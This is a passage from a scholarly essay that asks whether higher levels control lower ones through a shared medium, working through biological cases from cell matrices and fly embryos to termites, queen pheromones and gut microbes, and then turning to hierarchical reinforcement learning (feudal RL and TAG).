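Their model treats the brain as a set of neural networks, each acting as a mathematical function. The whole is the set of functions, and the parts are the neurons and the strengths of the connections between them. The target is a rule about how the functions combine, for example that two of them should give the same result in either order. Any difference between the two results is the error, and the connections change to reduce it.

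A much smaller example (with invented numbers) shows what is attractive about this. Take the functions

f(x) = 2x + 1 and g(x) = 3x + 1

If f(x) = 2x + 1 and g(x) = 3x + 1, applying g and then f gives 6x + 3, while applying f and then g gives 6x + 4, an error of 1. Changing g to 3x + 2 removes the error, because both orders then give 6x + 5. The error exists only for the pair, since no number in f or g was wrong on its own. It also exists before the correction, so this proposal deals with the problem of timing.

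However, an error that exists only for the pair doesn't change anything until some device runs the functions in both orders, compares the results and adjusts a number. In a brain, that device would have to consist of neurons or something like them. The whole isn't acting on its own parts in either case, because the device is either one of those parts or something outside the whole. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi concede part of this when they say that changing the target rule requires additional circuits outside the part-whole hierarchy. Their model is a good example of parts controlling a variable that only the whole has, but it doesn't show that the whole controls its parts.

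### Reshaping the options of the parts

In *Collective intelligence*, McMillen and the biologist Michael Levin (2024) argue that higher levels of organisation deform the energy landscape of their subunits and leave the subunits to find their own way through it. An energy landscape represents all the states something could be in as hills and valleys, in which the thing tends to move downhill. A higher level can therefore influence where its subunits go by reshaping the landscape, without directing each move. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, similarly claim that components distort the spaces in which their own subcomponents move.

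This is close to environment-mediated control. Like the manager with the locked door, the higher level doesn't need to plan the lower agent's every step, as long as the lower agent is good at reaching its goals.

It is less clear what deforms the landscape. McMillen and Levin mention an experiment with keratocytes, a type of crawling cell. In an electric field, intact keratocytes move towards the cathode, but fragments of them move towards the anode. They present this as a small case of a collective bending the landscape for its components. A fragment inside an intact cell does go the opposite way from the one it would take alone. But the difference is that the rest of the cell is present, and the rest of the cell is distinct from the fragment and could simply be overpowering it or signalling to it.

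McMillen and Levin's example of twinning supports the same conclusion. An early duck embryo is a sheet of thousands of cells that would normally form one animal. If an experimenter scratches the sheet, each island of cells can begin to organise its own embryo before the scratches heal, producing conjoined twins or triplets. Their explanation is that each island does not sense the others. If so, the unity of the embryo depends on influences that pass between cells, which a scratch can interrupt.

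The hardest example for Craver and Bechtel is an amphibian's tail that slowly turns into a limb after an experimenter grafts it onto the animal's flank. Cells at the tip become toes, although nothing is wrong in their immediate surroundings, because they are tail-tip cells at the tip of a tail. McMillen and Levin conclude that the error exists only at the level of the whole body and that the decision flows down from there. They are right that nobody could describe the error by looking at the tip alone. But the base of the tail now touches flank tissue, and a signal could travel from cell to cell from there to the tip. The experiment doesn't establish whether this happens, but it does show that the variable under control can be a property of the whole body, which is compatible with every cause being one of the body's parts.

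Fields and Levin allow this reading themselves. They extend the word "environment" to include the internal components around an inner module, so one part of a body can be another part's environment. On that definition, a tissue that changes a cell's options is a set of parts acting on another part, either directly or through something between them, such as the protein mesh called the extracellular matrix. Levin's group also judges such descriptions by how well they help people predict and control a system, and a description can be useful in that way without establishing what causes what.

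### Guidance by a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea's field theory defines goal-directed behaviour by its persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and its plasticity, the tendency to find that course from different starting points. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that both come from a larger field that surrounds the goal-directed entity and guides it without fixing every detail of its movement.

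Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle keeps to a straight line by using polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea also argue that a beetle with a fixed sequence of steps stored in its brain would go wrong the first time something knocked it sideways, whereas the light is still there after every knock. The beetle still needs its nervous system, but its nervous system doesn't contain the information about which way is out.

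Craver and Bechtel's objection doesn't apply to this case, because the beetle is inside the light but isn't part of it. In field theory, then, a "higher level" surrounds the things below it rather than being composed of them. This is also true in the theory's example from embryos. Cells release substances that form gradients much larger than any cell, called morphogenetic fields, and these gradients guide the cells' movement and development. A cell is not part of the gradient, but Babcock and McShea say that when a field guides something inside an organism, both are parts of the organism. They are clearly describing parts that act on other parts through a medium.

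Babcock and McShea are less careful about hurricanes, saying that a hurricane as a whole directs its eye and the wall of cloud around the eye. If "the hurricane" means the larger rotating mass of air outside the eye wall, one part is directing another, but if it includes the eye wall, Craver and Bechtel's objection applies in full. Babcock and McShea say in a note that they embrace downward causation but prefer to say "upper direction" so that they can stay out of the argument.

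Field theory also uses "control" in a looser sense that includes mere influence. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributes the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, Babcock and McShea say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. By that standard, the sun controls the shadow on a sundial. The sky has no preferred position for a beetle and does nothing when the beetle strays, so the light influences the beetle, but the beetle corrects its own course.

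García-Valdecasas (2025) similarly complains, in *Living systems are targeted*, that field theory counts too many physical processes as goal-directed. He separates terminal processes, which run down towards greater disorder, from targeted ones, which use that tendency to keep a system away from equilibrium. Living systems are targeted, and they generate their own sources of guidance. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, so they would not consider the theory's breadth a mistake.

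The disagreement about the rock may be partly verbal, but the point about generating guidance matters for control. An embryo's cells produce its gradients, so the gradients are the medium rather than the controller. To find an upper agent in the embryo, one would have to check whether the cells that produce the gradients adjust their output when development goes off course.

### Many controllers and no top

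William Bechtel, who co-wrote the original objection, has since worked with Leonardo Bich on how organisms do control themselves. *Grounding cognition* (Bechtel and Bich, 2021) distinguishes production mechanisms, which do things such as making proteins or moving the organism, from control mechanisms, which adjust them. A control mechanism measures some condition and changes a flexible constraint in another mechanism. In plumbing, a valve would be a flexible constraint and a pipe wall a fixed one.

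The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating whip-like filaments called flagella, each driven by a motor. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the bacterium runs straight, and when one or more turn clockwise, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Receptors near the surface detect food and toxins and, through a chain of proteins, affect how long the motors keep turning anticlockwise, so the bacterium makes longer runs when conditions are improving. The motors and filaments are the production mechanism, and the receptors and protein chain are the control mechanism. Neither mechanism is part of the other, and the bacterium as a whole is not one of the causes in the chain.

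*Levels in Biological Organisms* (2022) argues that production mechanisms form a hierarchy while control mechanisms often form a heterarchy, a network with no single controller at the top, in which several controllers may act on the same mechanism. Its examples are cell division in *E. coli* and blood circulation in mammals. The circulatory system contains the heart and the heart contains muscle cells, so the production hierarchy is one of composition, but the controllers don't have to follow it. Bechtel and Bich allow for more controllers at higher levels of control than at lower ones, the reverse of the usual pyramid.

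Bich and Bechtel (2026), in *Autonomy and Heterarchy*, restate the view with glucose regulation in mammals as their main example. They claim that control in organisms commonly departs from several principles of hierarchy, a weaker claim than that organisms contain no hierarchies of control. In *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, Bechtel and Bich attribute most of this control to local controllers, which combine their own measurements with information from other controllers.

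Glucose regulation also shows how such controllers can interact through a shared medium. The pancreas releases insulin and glucagon into the blood, and these hormones change how much glucose the liver and other organs take up, store or release. This changes the blood glucose level, to which the pancreas responds. The pancreas and the liver are both parts of the body, and the blood connects them.

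Heterarchy doesn't by itself imply environment-mediated control, though. In *E. coli*, the last protein in the chain binds to a particular site on the motor, which looks more like a command than a change in shared surroundings. Bechtel and Bich hold that parts control other parts and that no single part need be in charge, but they leave open whether this control goes through a shared environment.

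### Rank, and what remains of composition

None of this applies to levels of rank, because a head of department and a worker are two people, the head's instruction comes before the worker's response, and the response doesn't cause the instruction. Craver and Bechtel distinguish levels of rank from levels of composition. When they discuss a general who dies of a heart attack, they specify that they mean the general as a living body, of which the heart is a component, and not as the holder of a military rank. They see no puzzle if a virus kills her instead, since the virus is not one of her components and large things interact with small things all the time.

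Ohmura and Kuniyoshi make the same distinction, although they disagree with Craver and Bechtel about wholes. They call it commonplace for a higher system to control a physically separate lower one, as the motor cortex controls muscles. The difficulty returns only when someone says that the department or the army gives the order. In practice some member gives it, perhaps under rules that other members wrote.

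For levels of composition, the objection rules out only the whole as a controller in addition to its parts. Parts can still hold a property of the whole steady, as the cells did with the density of the sheet, by acting on one another directly or through a medium. A whole can also still act on things that are not its parts. Environment-mediated control loses little, because its definition already requires two agents with something shared between them, and a sheet of cells and cell 57, which is part of it, are not related in that way.

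The objection also affects the test of holding the medium fixed while varying the upper agent. If the upper agent is the whole sheet, this cannot be done cleanly, because any change to the sheet changes at least one of its parts, and that part may be cell 57. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi note the same difficulty, saying that nobody has a clear method for changing a cause at the level of the whole independently of the parts. But an experimenter can vary what the other 999 cells do, keep the fluid and pressure around cell 57 constant, and see whether that cell still stops dividing.

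## Cells, insect colonies and gut microbes

Biologists say that a nerve controls a muscle, that the mesh around a cell controls whether the cell divides, and that an ant queen controls whether her daughters lay eggs. In each case, the controller and what it controls are distinct things, so the objection to a whole acting on its own parts doesn't apply. The cases differ in how the effect travels and in whether anything compares the result with a target.

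### Nerve and muscle

A motor neuron carries impulses from the spinal cord to a muscle, where its branches end at individual muscle fibres. In adult mammals each fibre normally has a junction with only one motor neuron. When an impulse arrives, the neuron releases the chemical acetylcholine into a gap about 50 nanometres wide. Receptors on the fibre bind the chemical, and the fibre contracts. An enzyme breaks down the acetylcholine within about a millisecond, clearing the gap for the next impulse.

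In the 1850s the French physiologist Claude Bernard located this junction with curare, an arrow poison. In a poisoned frog, stimulating the nerve no longer moved the muscle, although the muscle still contracted when he stimulated it directly. A nerve soaked in the poison could still carry impulses. The curare therefore had to be acting where nerve and muscle meet, and blocking that gap stopped the neuron from affecting the fibre at all.

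The neuromuscular junction is a case of direct command, although the signal crosses the last 50 nanometres through a fluid. The neuron changes the fluid, and the muscle fibre senses the change. The fluid also has dynamics of its own, because the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine works whether or not the neuron is firing. But the gap serves one sender and one recipient, the fibre's only response to acetylcholine is to contract, and a fibre that loses its nerve wastes away.

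*Integrating Multicellular Systems* (Bich 2024) notes that nerves are faster than hormones, which the blood distributes throughout the body, and can reach one particular place. It also describes a hypothesis about how nerves originated, in which some early cells released signal molecules into the tissue around them. Diffusion worked badly in larger bodies, so these cells may have grown projections, which eventually joined into nerve nets. If this is right, evolution gradually turned a broadcast into a reserved channel, and there may be no sharp point at which one became the other.

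Sensors in the muscle signal its length to the spinal cord, which adjusts the next impulses. This loop controls the muscle's length. The motor neuron carries the impulses to the muscle but doesn't detect whether the limb has moved.

### The mesh around cells

Many animal cells sit in the extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins and carbohydrates that cells secrete around themselves. In *Understanding Multicellularity*, Bich, Pradeu and Moreau (2019) criticize biologists for treating cells as the only active parts of a body. They call the matrix a control subsystem in its own right, even though it is not made of cells.

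Like Bechtel and Bich, they reserve the word "control" for structures that sense conditions and act differently depending on them, so a pipe wall does not count. The matrix seems to qualify, because mechanical forces can alter its proteins and so change how they act on cells, and because it releases stored growth factors under particular conditions.

Dupont and colleagues (2011), in *Role of YAP/TAZ in mechanotransduction*, grew cells on stiff and soft gels to test the effects of stiffness. The proteins YAP and TAZ, which switch on genes when they are in the nucleus, stayed there on stiff gels but mostly remained outside it on soft ones. Stem cells tended to become bone cells on a stiff gel and fat cells on a soft one. Removing YAP and TAZ made cells on a stiff gel behave as if it were soft. An activated form of YAP had the opposite effect, making cells unresponsive to their physical surroundings.

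The experimenters, not an upper agent, changed the medium in these gels. This showed that the cells have a rule for responding to stiffness. The experimenters then changed that rule without changing the medium.

The arrangement of the matrix matters as well as its stiffness. Bich describes work by Montévil and Soto on mammary gland cells, which multiply unless something restrains them. In a matrix of globules, the cells can't attach and move, and form a hollow sphere. In a matrix of fibres, they pull themselves along the fibres and form something like a duct. The fibres work rather like the corridor, leaving some directions open and closing others.

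The matrix can meet Bich and colleagues' criteria for a controller without being an upper agent. They require only that a controller sense something, act on it and help maintain the organism. They don't require a target value, and nothing in the matrix compares its present stiffness with a preferred one. In the terms used so far, the matrix is a medium, and the agents are the cells that secrete, stiffen and dissolve it. This is closer to the picture in *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023), where cells use their surroundings as a "stigmergic scratchpad".

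Cells often build a shared extracellular matrix without any one of them being in charge. *Volvox carteri* is a spherical green alga of about 2,000 cells, and matrix makes up most of its bulk. No single cell controls how that matrix forms. AlphaGalileo's *How Cells Build Complex Structures as a Team*, a press release about a 2025 study, reports that the cells contribute very different amounts of protein to the matrix, yet the organism stays round.

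Bich also describes a simpler arrangement in biofilms, which are colonies of bacteria that stick to a surface. The matrix around a bacterium jams its flagella. This triggers a change inside the cell that makes it produce more matrix, which jams its neighbours' flagella. The cascade is effective at stopping many bacteria from leaving, but it has no target for how many to stop.

Some animal cells do keep a variable near a target. Brown and colleagues (1998), in *Tensional homeostasis in dermal fibroblasts*, put skin cells in a collagen gel, then stretched or slackened it. The cells pulled less when the gel was stretched and harder when it was slackened, so they were controlling the tension in the medium. Any neighbour that responds to tension will be affected, but the cells aren't regulating its behaviour.

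### A gradient in the fly embryo

A morphogen is a substance whose concentration affects what a cell becomes. For its first few hours, a fruit-fly embryo is one large cell with thousands of nuclei in a shared fluid. The mother leaves the RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the front end of the egg. The embryo makes the protein there, and it spreads backwards while breaking down, so its concentration falls off roughly as

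c(x) = c₀ × e^(−x/λ)

Here x is the distance from the front, c₀ is the concentration at the front, and λ is about 100 micrometres, in an embryo about 500 micrometres long. Suppose that a nucleus switches on a gene wherever the concentration exceeds a threshold θ. The boundary of the region where the gene is on lies at

x = λ × ln(c₀ / θ)

Doubling c₀ should move the boundary back by λ × ln 2, or about 69 micrometres. Driever and Nüsslein-Volhard (1988) tested this by varying how many copies of the bicoid gene the mother had. The more copies she had, the further back the embryo's head structures formed. Later measurements found smaller shifts than the formula predicts, so a fixed threshold for one protein can't fully explain the response.

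Dubuis and colleagues (2013), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured how much the activity of four gap genes reveals about a nucleus's position. These genes are among the first in the embryo to respond to the mother's gradients. The level of a single gap protein carries nearly two bits about position, whereas a gene that was simply on in one half and off in the other would carry one, so intermediate levels also carry information. Together the four proteins carry a little over four bits, which is enough to place a nucleus to within about 1% of the embryo's length and nearly enough to give each row of nuclei its own identity.

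Bicoid supplies only some of those four bits. Tkačik, Callan and Bialek (2008) estimated that about one and a half bits pass from Bicoid to Hunchback, a gap protein it regulates directly. The mother also sets up gradients from the other end of the egg, and the gap genes affect one another. These interactions can combine information and filter out noise, but by the information bound they can't add information about position beyond what the mother's gradients carry, taken together and over time.

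The Bicoid gradient has no reserved channel, since the protein drifts past every nucleus. It has its own dynamics, and the nuclei add to the same fluid, because their gap proteins spread to neighbouring nuclei. The gradient is also very precise. But the mother sets c₀ before she lays the egg, and she gets no feedback on where the head formed. Like the manager who locks the corridor once and goes home, she influences her offspring's layout without controlling it.

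### Termites: scent, shape or damp

Grassé suggested that termites building a nest mark each pellet of soil with a scent, the "cement pheromone", which prompts other termites to drop their own pellets nearby. Bruinsma (1979), in *An analysis of building behaviour of the termite Macrotermes subhyalinus (Rambur)*, concluded that scents from building sites, trails and the queen guide workers to the right place. Once there, workers also respond to touch.

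Bruinsma also found that week-old soil produced as strong a reaction as fresh soil, as Bardunias, Calovi and colleagues (2020) point out in *The extension of internal humidity levels beyond the soil surface*. This is a problem for this account because termites have to walk over old soil to reach the new edge of a mound, and a scent that doesn't fade can't direct them there. Bruinsma suggested that wetter soil gives off more of the pheromone. Bardunias and colleagues reply that the scent would then only indicate moisture, which the water vapour from wet soil already does.

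They propose that a bubble of humid air extends a short way beyond the mound, and that termites carry wet soil to its edge and drop it there. The wet soil then pushes the bubble outwards. At active building sites in Namibia, relative humidity was about 93% in the troughs between ridges of fresh soil, 89% at the rim of a ridge and 61% half a centimetre above it. An artificial breeze lowered the humidity at the rim to 71% but left the troughs unchanged. Termites brought up about 77 grams of soil in 12 hours under closed plastic cups, compared with 41 grams under cups with slits.

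Because slits let out more than moisture, the researchers also varied humidity in a laboratory chamber. In four hours, 35 workers moved 6.8 grams of soil at 80% humidity and 4.9 grams at 40%. The difference was significant but much smaller than the one in the field, so other cues may also matter.

The shape of the structure is one candidate. Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues (2018), in *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*, put groups of 25 workers on a 3D-printed surface with hollows, bumps and flat areas, and coated it with nest soil. By mounting the surface flat, at 45 degrees and upright, they changed the slope and height of every point but not its curvature. The termites consistently moved soil in the hollows, whatever the slope or height. Calovi and colleagues also note that nobody had yet identified a cement pheromone, and that the shape of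 a structure preserves a record of past work much longer than a scent would.

Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, found that termites built in the opposite places, on bumps. They studied another species, *Coptotermes gestroi*, and gave groups of 50 workers and five soldiers a damp clay disk with loose pellets, heated to 100°C for an hour to destroy any chemical marks. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mostly on the tips of two clay pillars and around the disk's edge. The loose pellets allowed them to build without digging. Facchini and colleagues argue that the earlier study, which couldn't separate building from digging, had mainly measured digging.

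The tip of a pillar is both high and sharply curved. To separate the two effects, Facchini and colleagues replaced the pillars with a wall of constant height that was most curved at its ends. In 7 of 11 experiments the deposits were concentrated at the ends, which favours curvature, but not overwhelmingly. But curvature doesn't easily explain the deposits at the rim of the disk, because the surface there was almost flat. The rim was where damp clay met dry plastic, so water evaporated quickly there.

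The researchers then repeated the setup without termites, wetting the clay with sodium bicarbonate solution, which left salt wherever the most water evaporated. The salt built up in the same places as the termites' pellets. Curvature and evaporation are correlated almost everywhere, because a sharp tip loses water faster than a flat surface. The two cues are close to response-equivalent in Paredes García's sense, but they differ at the rim of the disk.

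A peer reviewer of *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* initially thought it lacked an array of humidity probes to measure evaporation directly. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* had already noted that termites could follow curvature without sensing it, by responding to humidity or even to a pheromone that varies with it. The unmarked pellets show that *Coptotermes* termites don't need cement pheromone to choose their first building sites, but not that pheromones are irrelevant later on or in other species.

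The best candidate for an upper agent is the queen of *Macrotermes subhyalinus*. Hill and Bullock (2015) describe how workers start a nest by building a dome around their much larger, immobile queen, and Bruinsma found that she gives off a building pheromone. Neither finding gives a reason to think that she compares the dome with anything.

Otherwise, the workers and the wind all change the same medium. Bruinsma discusses Stuart's idea that termites build in response to a disturbance, such as a draught, and stop once building has removed it. Such a termite would be controlling a small part of its surroundings, but Bruinsma could identify only several sources of negative feedback. For example, scents fade, and workers lose 20–40% of their weight as they build and stop if they can't drink. None of these gives a termite a target for the shape of the mound.

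### Queens: control or signal?

In most colonies of ants, bees and wasps, workers rarely lay eggs while a fertile queen is present. *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants* explains that this is surprising because workers can usually produce sons from unfertilised eggs, and a worker shares more genes with her own sons (relatedness 0.5) than with the queen's (0.25). The workers are responding to chemicals that the queen secretes or carries on her body. Queens rarely use force to stop workers from laying, except in very small colonies.

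Keller and Nonacs (1993), in *The role of queen pheromones in social insects*, asked whether queens use pheromones to control workers or to signal to them. Control would mean suppressing the workers' reproduction against their interests. A signal would indicate that a fertile queen is present, and workers would refrain from laying because that serves their own interests. Keller and Nonacs found no conclusive evidence of control and thought signalling was more likely to evolve.

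The explanation in terms of signalling needs some reason why a worker would benefit from not laying. Ratnieks (1988) supplied one by calculating a worker's relatedness to the sons of other workers. If the queen has mated equally with k males, this is

1/8 + 1/(4k)

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons is 0.375, compared with 0.25 to the queen's sons, so she benefits more from raising her sisters' sons. With ten mates, her relatedness to her sisters' sons falls to 0.15. Workers benefit from destroying one another's eggs once the queen has mated with more than two males. A worker is still most closely related to her own sons, but she gains little by laying an egg that her sisters will probably eat.

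The control and signal hypotheses predict different evolutionary outcomes. *Queen Recognition Signals in Two Primitively Eusocial Halictid Bees* explains that control should lead to an arms race in which workers evolve resistance and queens evolve new chemicals, making pheromones complex and varied. An honest signal would be more stable. Researchers have identified saturated hydrocarbons, waxy compounds on the insect's surface, as queen pheromones in several distantly related groups, which fits the signal hypothesis.

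Researchers disagree about how far this similarity extends. A study of the bumblebee *Bombus impatiens* concluded that pentacosane, a queen pheromone in a related bumblebee, did not affect workers' reproduction. Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2017), in *Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees*, replied that the study averaged fewer than 14 observations per treatment and could easily have missed a real effect. Several of them were not neutral, having worked on the original finding, but their point about sample size doesn't depend on that. *Bumblebee size polymorphism and worker response to queen pheromone* had earlier called for replications of newly discovered pheromones.

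A signal also has to be hard to fake, or sterile queens and cheating workers would use it too. Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues (2017), in *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp*, treated common wasp workers with methoprene, a substance that mimics juvenile hormone. The workers overproduced known queen pheromones, and their surface chemicals became more like a queen's. If the same hormone affects both fertility and scent, an insect can't easily change one without the other. *Effects of juvenile hormone in fertility and fertility-signaling in workers* cites a finding that wasp workers who reproduce smell more like queens than other workers do, which would help their sisters catch them.

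Some evidence from honeybees suggests manipulation. Vergoz, Schreurs and Mercer (2007) found that exposure to the queen's pheromone stopped young workers from learning to associate an odour with an electric shock, though they could still learn to associate one with food. Being unable to learn about danger seems unlikely to benefit a worker, but the experiment tested learning, not egg-laying. *Queen Recognition Signals* describes the signal hypothesis as the more prominent one but accepts that most studies are consistent with either hypothesis.

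Neither hypothesis gives the queen a target. Even if her pheromone suppressed workers' ovaries against their interests, she could release it at a constant rate whatever the workers did. To test for control in the sense used here, an experimenter would have to get some workers to develop eggs and see whether the queen then produced more pheromone. A queen in a small colony who attacks a particular worker comes closer to this kind of control, because she is presumably responding to something she has detected about that worker.

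Queen pheromones are also a mixed case when it comes to the channel. They reach any insect nearby rather than a chosen recipient. But if the signal hypothesis is right, their function is to carry one message from one kind of sender, so they are more like a public announcement than a physical constraint such as a locked door.

### The gut and its microbes

Foster and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash*, argue that animals evolve to steer their gut microbes because the microbes won't reliably help them otherwise. The microbes evolve mainly to compete with one another, and a strain that used energy to help the host would also benefit competitors that had contributed nothing. The host has trillions of bacteria, too many to deal with individually, but it can change the conditions in which they compete through its mucus, acidity, oxygen, nutrients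 and antibodies.

Byndloss and colleagues (2017) studied oxygen in the colons of mice. Some gut bacteria produce butyrate, a fatty acid that the cells lining the colon use as fuel. These cells detect butyrate through a receptor called PPAR-γ and burn fatty acids, which consumes oxygen and leaves little for the bacteria. When the researchers used an antibiotic to kill many of the butyrate producers, more oxygen and nitrate became available in the gut. This gave an advantage to *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which can use both.

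Byndloss and colleagues call this pathway homeostatic, but the loop can also reinforce a change. Butyrate producers thrive without oxygen, so losing some of them makes conditions worse for the rest. The loop can keep the gut in its usual state after a small disturbance but push it further away after a large one. It has no obvious set point for the mix of species.

A better candidate for control is the zone, about 50 micrometres wide, that separates most bacteria from the lining of a mouse's small intestine. Vaishnava and colleagues (2011) found that this separation depends on RegIIIγ, an antibacterial protein that lining cells release when they detect bacteria. In mice without the protein, many more bacteria reached the lining. Here one agent senses a variable, probably the number of bacteria near the lining, and changes the mucus until fewer remain.

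The protein kills bacteria, so it steers the population rather than any individual bacterium. Like the controllers in the Game of Life experiment, the gut lining changes which attempts succeed without changing the attempts themselves. Unlike the manager in the corridor, the host can't assume that its microbes will keep the same response rule, because bacteria evolve quickly and a strain that resists the protein would multiply.

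### Where something holds a target

| Case | No reserved channel | Medium has its own dynamics | Others write to it | Own rule, no reward for obeying | Does an agent hold a target for the lower agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor neuron | No | Yes, briefly | No | No | The spinal loop does, for muscle length |
| Matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not shown; some cells hold one for the matrix |
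| Fly embryo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Termites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Queen pheromone | Partly | Yes | Yes, fertile workers | Disputed | Not shown |
| Gut lining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, for bacteria near the surface |

The fourth mark is the hardest to apply to living things because nobody trains cells. Natural selection can do a similar job where the two sides share an evolutionary interest. Cells in one body normally have almost the same genes, so selection tends to favour cells whose response to the matrix suits the whole animal, much as an engineer tunes an inner controller. Ants in a colony share only some of their genes, so biologists can argue about whom a worker ant's response serves. A bacterium and its host have no shared interest based on kinship, and the host has to cope with whatever response rule the bacterium has. Of the six cases, the gut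 is the closest to the example of a manager whose worker only wants to get home.

Termite building has nearly every feature of environment-mediated control, but it has no controller. A system can differ greatly from direct command simply because nothing in it controls the rest. "Influence" or "coordination" describes termites and the fly embryo more accurately than "control" does. The same is true of queen pheromones, unless someone shows that queens adjust them in response to what workers do.

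One could say that evolution set a target in all these cases, even if no animal holds it. Selection has favoured flies that put about the right amount of bicoid RNA into their eggs, but it acts over generations, by removing flies that do badly. When one egg gets twice the usual amount, the mother has already gone and can't remove the excess.

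## Learned hierarchies that set goals or alter observations

Natural selection takes many generations to fit a lower agent's response rule to what an upper agent needs. An engineer training software agents can do this much faster, and can also choose what each agent is rewarded for. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its response rule, or policy, to get more reward. Some hierarchies trained this way reward lower agents for following the upper agent's instructions, while others reward them for how well the task goes. Researchers can therefore study a reward for obeying separately from the other marks, which is hard to do in living things.

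### Paying for obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of managers to search a maze. They divided the maze into four regions, each region into four smaller ones, and so on, and gave every region a manager. A manager can order the one below it to move the searcher north, south, east or west, or to look for the goal within the current region. Only the lowest level moves the searcher.

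If a manager orders a move south, the manager below earns its reward when the searcher reaches the region to the south, even if the goal is in the north. It earns nothing if the searcher doesn't get there, even if the searcher finds the goal. Dayan and Hinton call this reward hiding, because the lower levels get no signal of whether the whole search is going well. Their design also hides information, so a manager has no access to the orders its superior received.

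This lets lower managers become good at moving around before the system has found the goal, because a mistaken order gives them as much practice as a correct one. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower at first than an ordinary learner with no hierarchy, but later became faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the lower managers could still use what they had learned about moving around, although the system took a while to stop searching the old location. One drawback is that each manager has to learn to carry out every order its superior might give, including useless ones.

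This is direct command, with the reward doing the job that engineering does in the cascade.

Later methods kept the basic design. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), a manager learns to choose a direction in a learned representation of a game's states, and a worker earns reward for moving in that direction. The method relaxes reward hiding by also giving the worker reward from the game. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extends the idea to several workers acting at once, each with a goal from the same manager. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) still describes feudal methods as having managers that set subgoals and workers that learn to achieve them.

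### TAG: each level as an environment

*TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hierarchy without subgoals. The name stands for TAME Agent Framework, after Levin's theory of biological agents, which inspired it. An ordinary reinforcement learner acts on its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. An upper agent in TAG does the same, but its environment consists of the agents on the level below. Every level has the same software interface, called LevelEnv, so a designer can stack any number of levels and use different learning algorithms on each.

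In a system with three levels, one step of the middle level goes as follows:

1. The middle level receives the top agent's action, which contains a signal for each middle agent.
2. Each middle agent chooses its own action, using that signal and the latest messages from below.
3. The bottom level receives these actions and runs the same procedure. Its agents act in the real environment, which returns new observations and rewards.
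4. Each middle agent uses a communication function, φ, to convert the observations and rewards from below into a message and a reward for the top agent.
5. During training, each middle agent stores the signal, what it observed, what it did and the reward, and then updates its policy.
6. The middle level returns its messages and rewards to the top.

Actions therefore flow down, and messages and rewards flow up. In most of the systems that Paolo and colleagues tested, φ is fixed in advance. The message joins the observations from below, and the reward is the sum of the rewards from below. The bottom agents receive only the real environment's reward, with nothing extra for following the level above.

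### The benchmarks

Paolo and colleagues tested TAG on two simulated tasks, each with four agents in the environment and at most 100 steps. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Balance, they have to coordinate their movements to keep a shared load stable.

Most of the systems use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some use MAPPO, a version in which several agents share a critic, the component that estimates future reward. The table compares the systems with a hand-written rule for Simple Spread that sends each agent to its own landmark by the shortest path.

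| System | Structure | Result on Simple Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3PPO | 1 top, 2 middle and 4 bottom agents | Matched the hand-written rule |
| 2MAPPO-PPO | The same, with MAPPO on the upper two levels | Matched the hand-written rule |
| 3PPO-comm | 3PPO with a learned φ | Below the systems with a fixed φ |
| 2PPO and MAPPO-PPO | 1 top and 4 bottom agents | Below the hand-written rule |
| MAPPO and independent PPO | 4 agents and no hierarchy | Similar to the two-level systems, after more training |
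| PPO | One learner controlling all four | Below the other baselines |

Paolo and colleagues report results as learning curves averaged over five training runs, with no table of final scores. On Balance, 3PPO-comm did significantly better than the baselines. Its φ compresses what an agent receives from below into eight numbers. φ learns to preserve as much of the original as possible, not to improve performance on the task, which may be why it helped on Balance but not on the other task.

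Paolo and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies learn faster and perform better, but their three-level systems differed from the two-level ones in more than depth. According to the training settings in the appendix, both three-level systems in the table with a fixed φ had a bonus for varied behaviour and an extra limit on how much a policy could change in each update, while neither two-level system had either. The upper levels of the three-level systems also acted only once for every two steps of the level below. Any of these differences could have contributed to the better scores.

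### The same wiring with two different rewards

Paolo and colleagues claim that TAG differs from feudal reinforcement learning because upper agents shape what lower agents observe instead of assigning them goals. They argue that this guides the lower agents while preserving their autonomy. In their notation, an agent at level l chooses its action by

a_l = π(a_{l+1}, o_{l−1})

where a_{l+1} is the action from the level above, o_{l−1} is the observation from the level below, and π is the agent's policy.

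But this is the form of direct command, R(observations, command). Dayan and Hinton use the same form, making an order from above part of the state on which the lower manager bases its choice. *OpenHA* (2025), a paper on Minecraft agents, uses it for a lower policy guided by a language model, and argues that it covers many recent models that turn images and language into actions. Such a general formula can't establish whether TAG's signal is a command.

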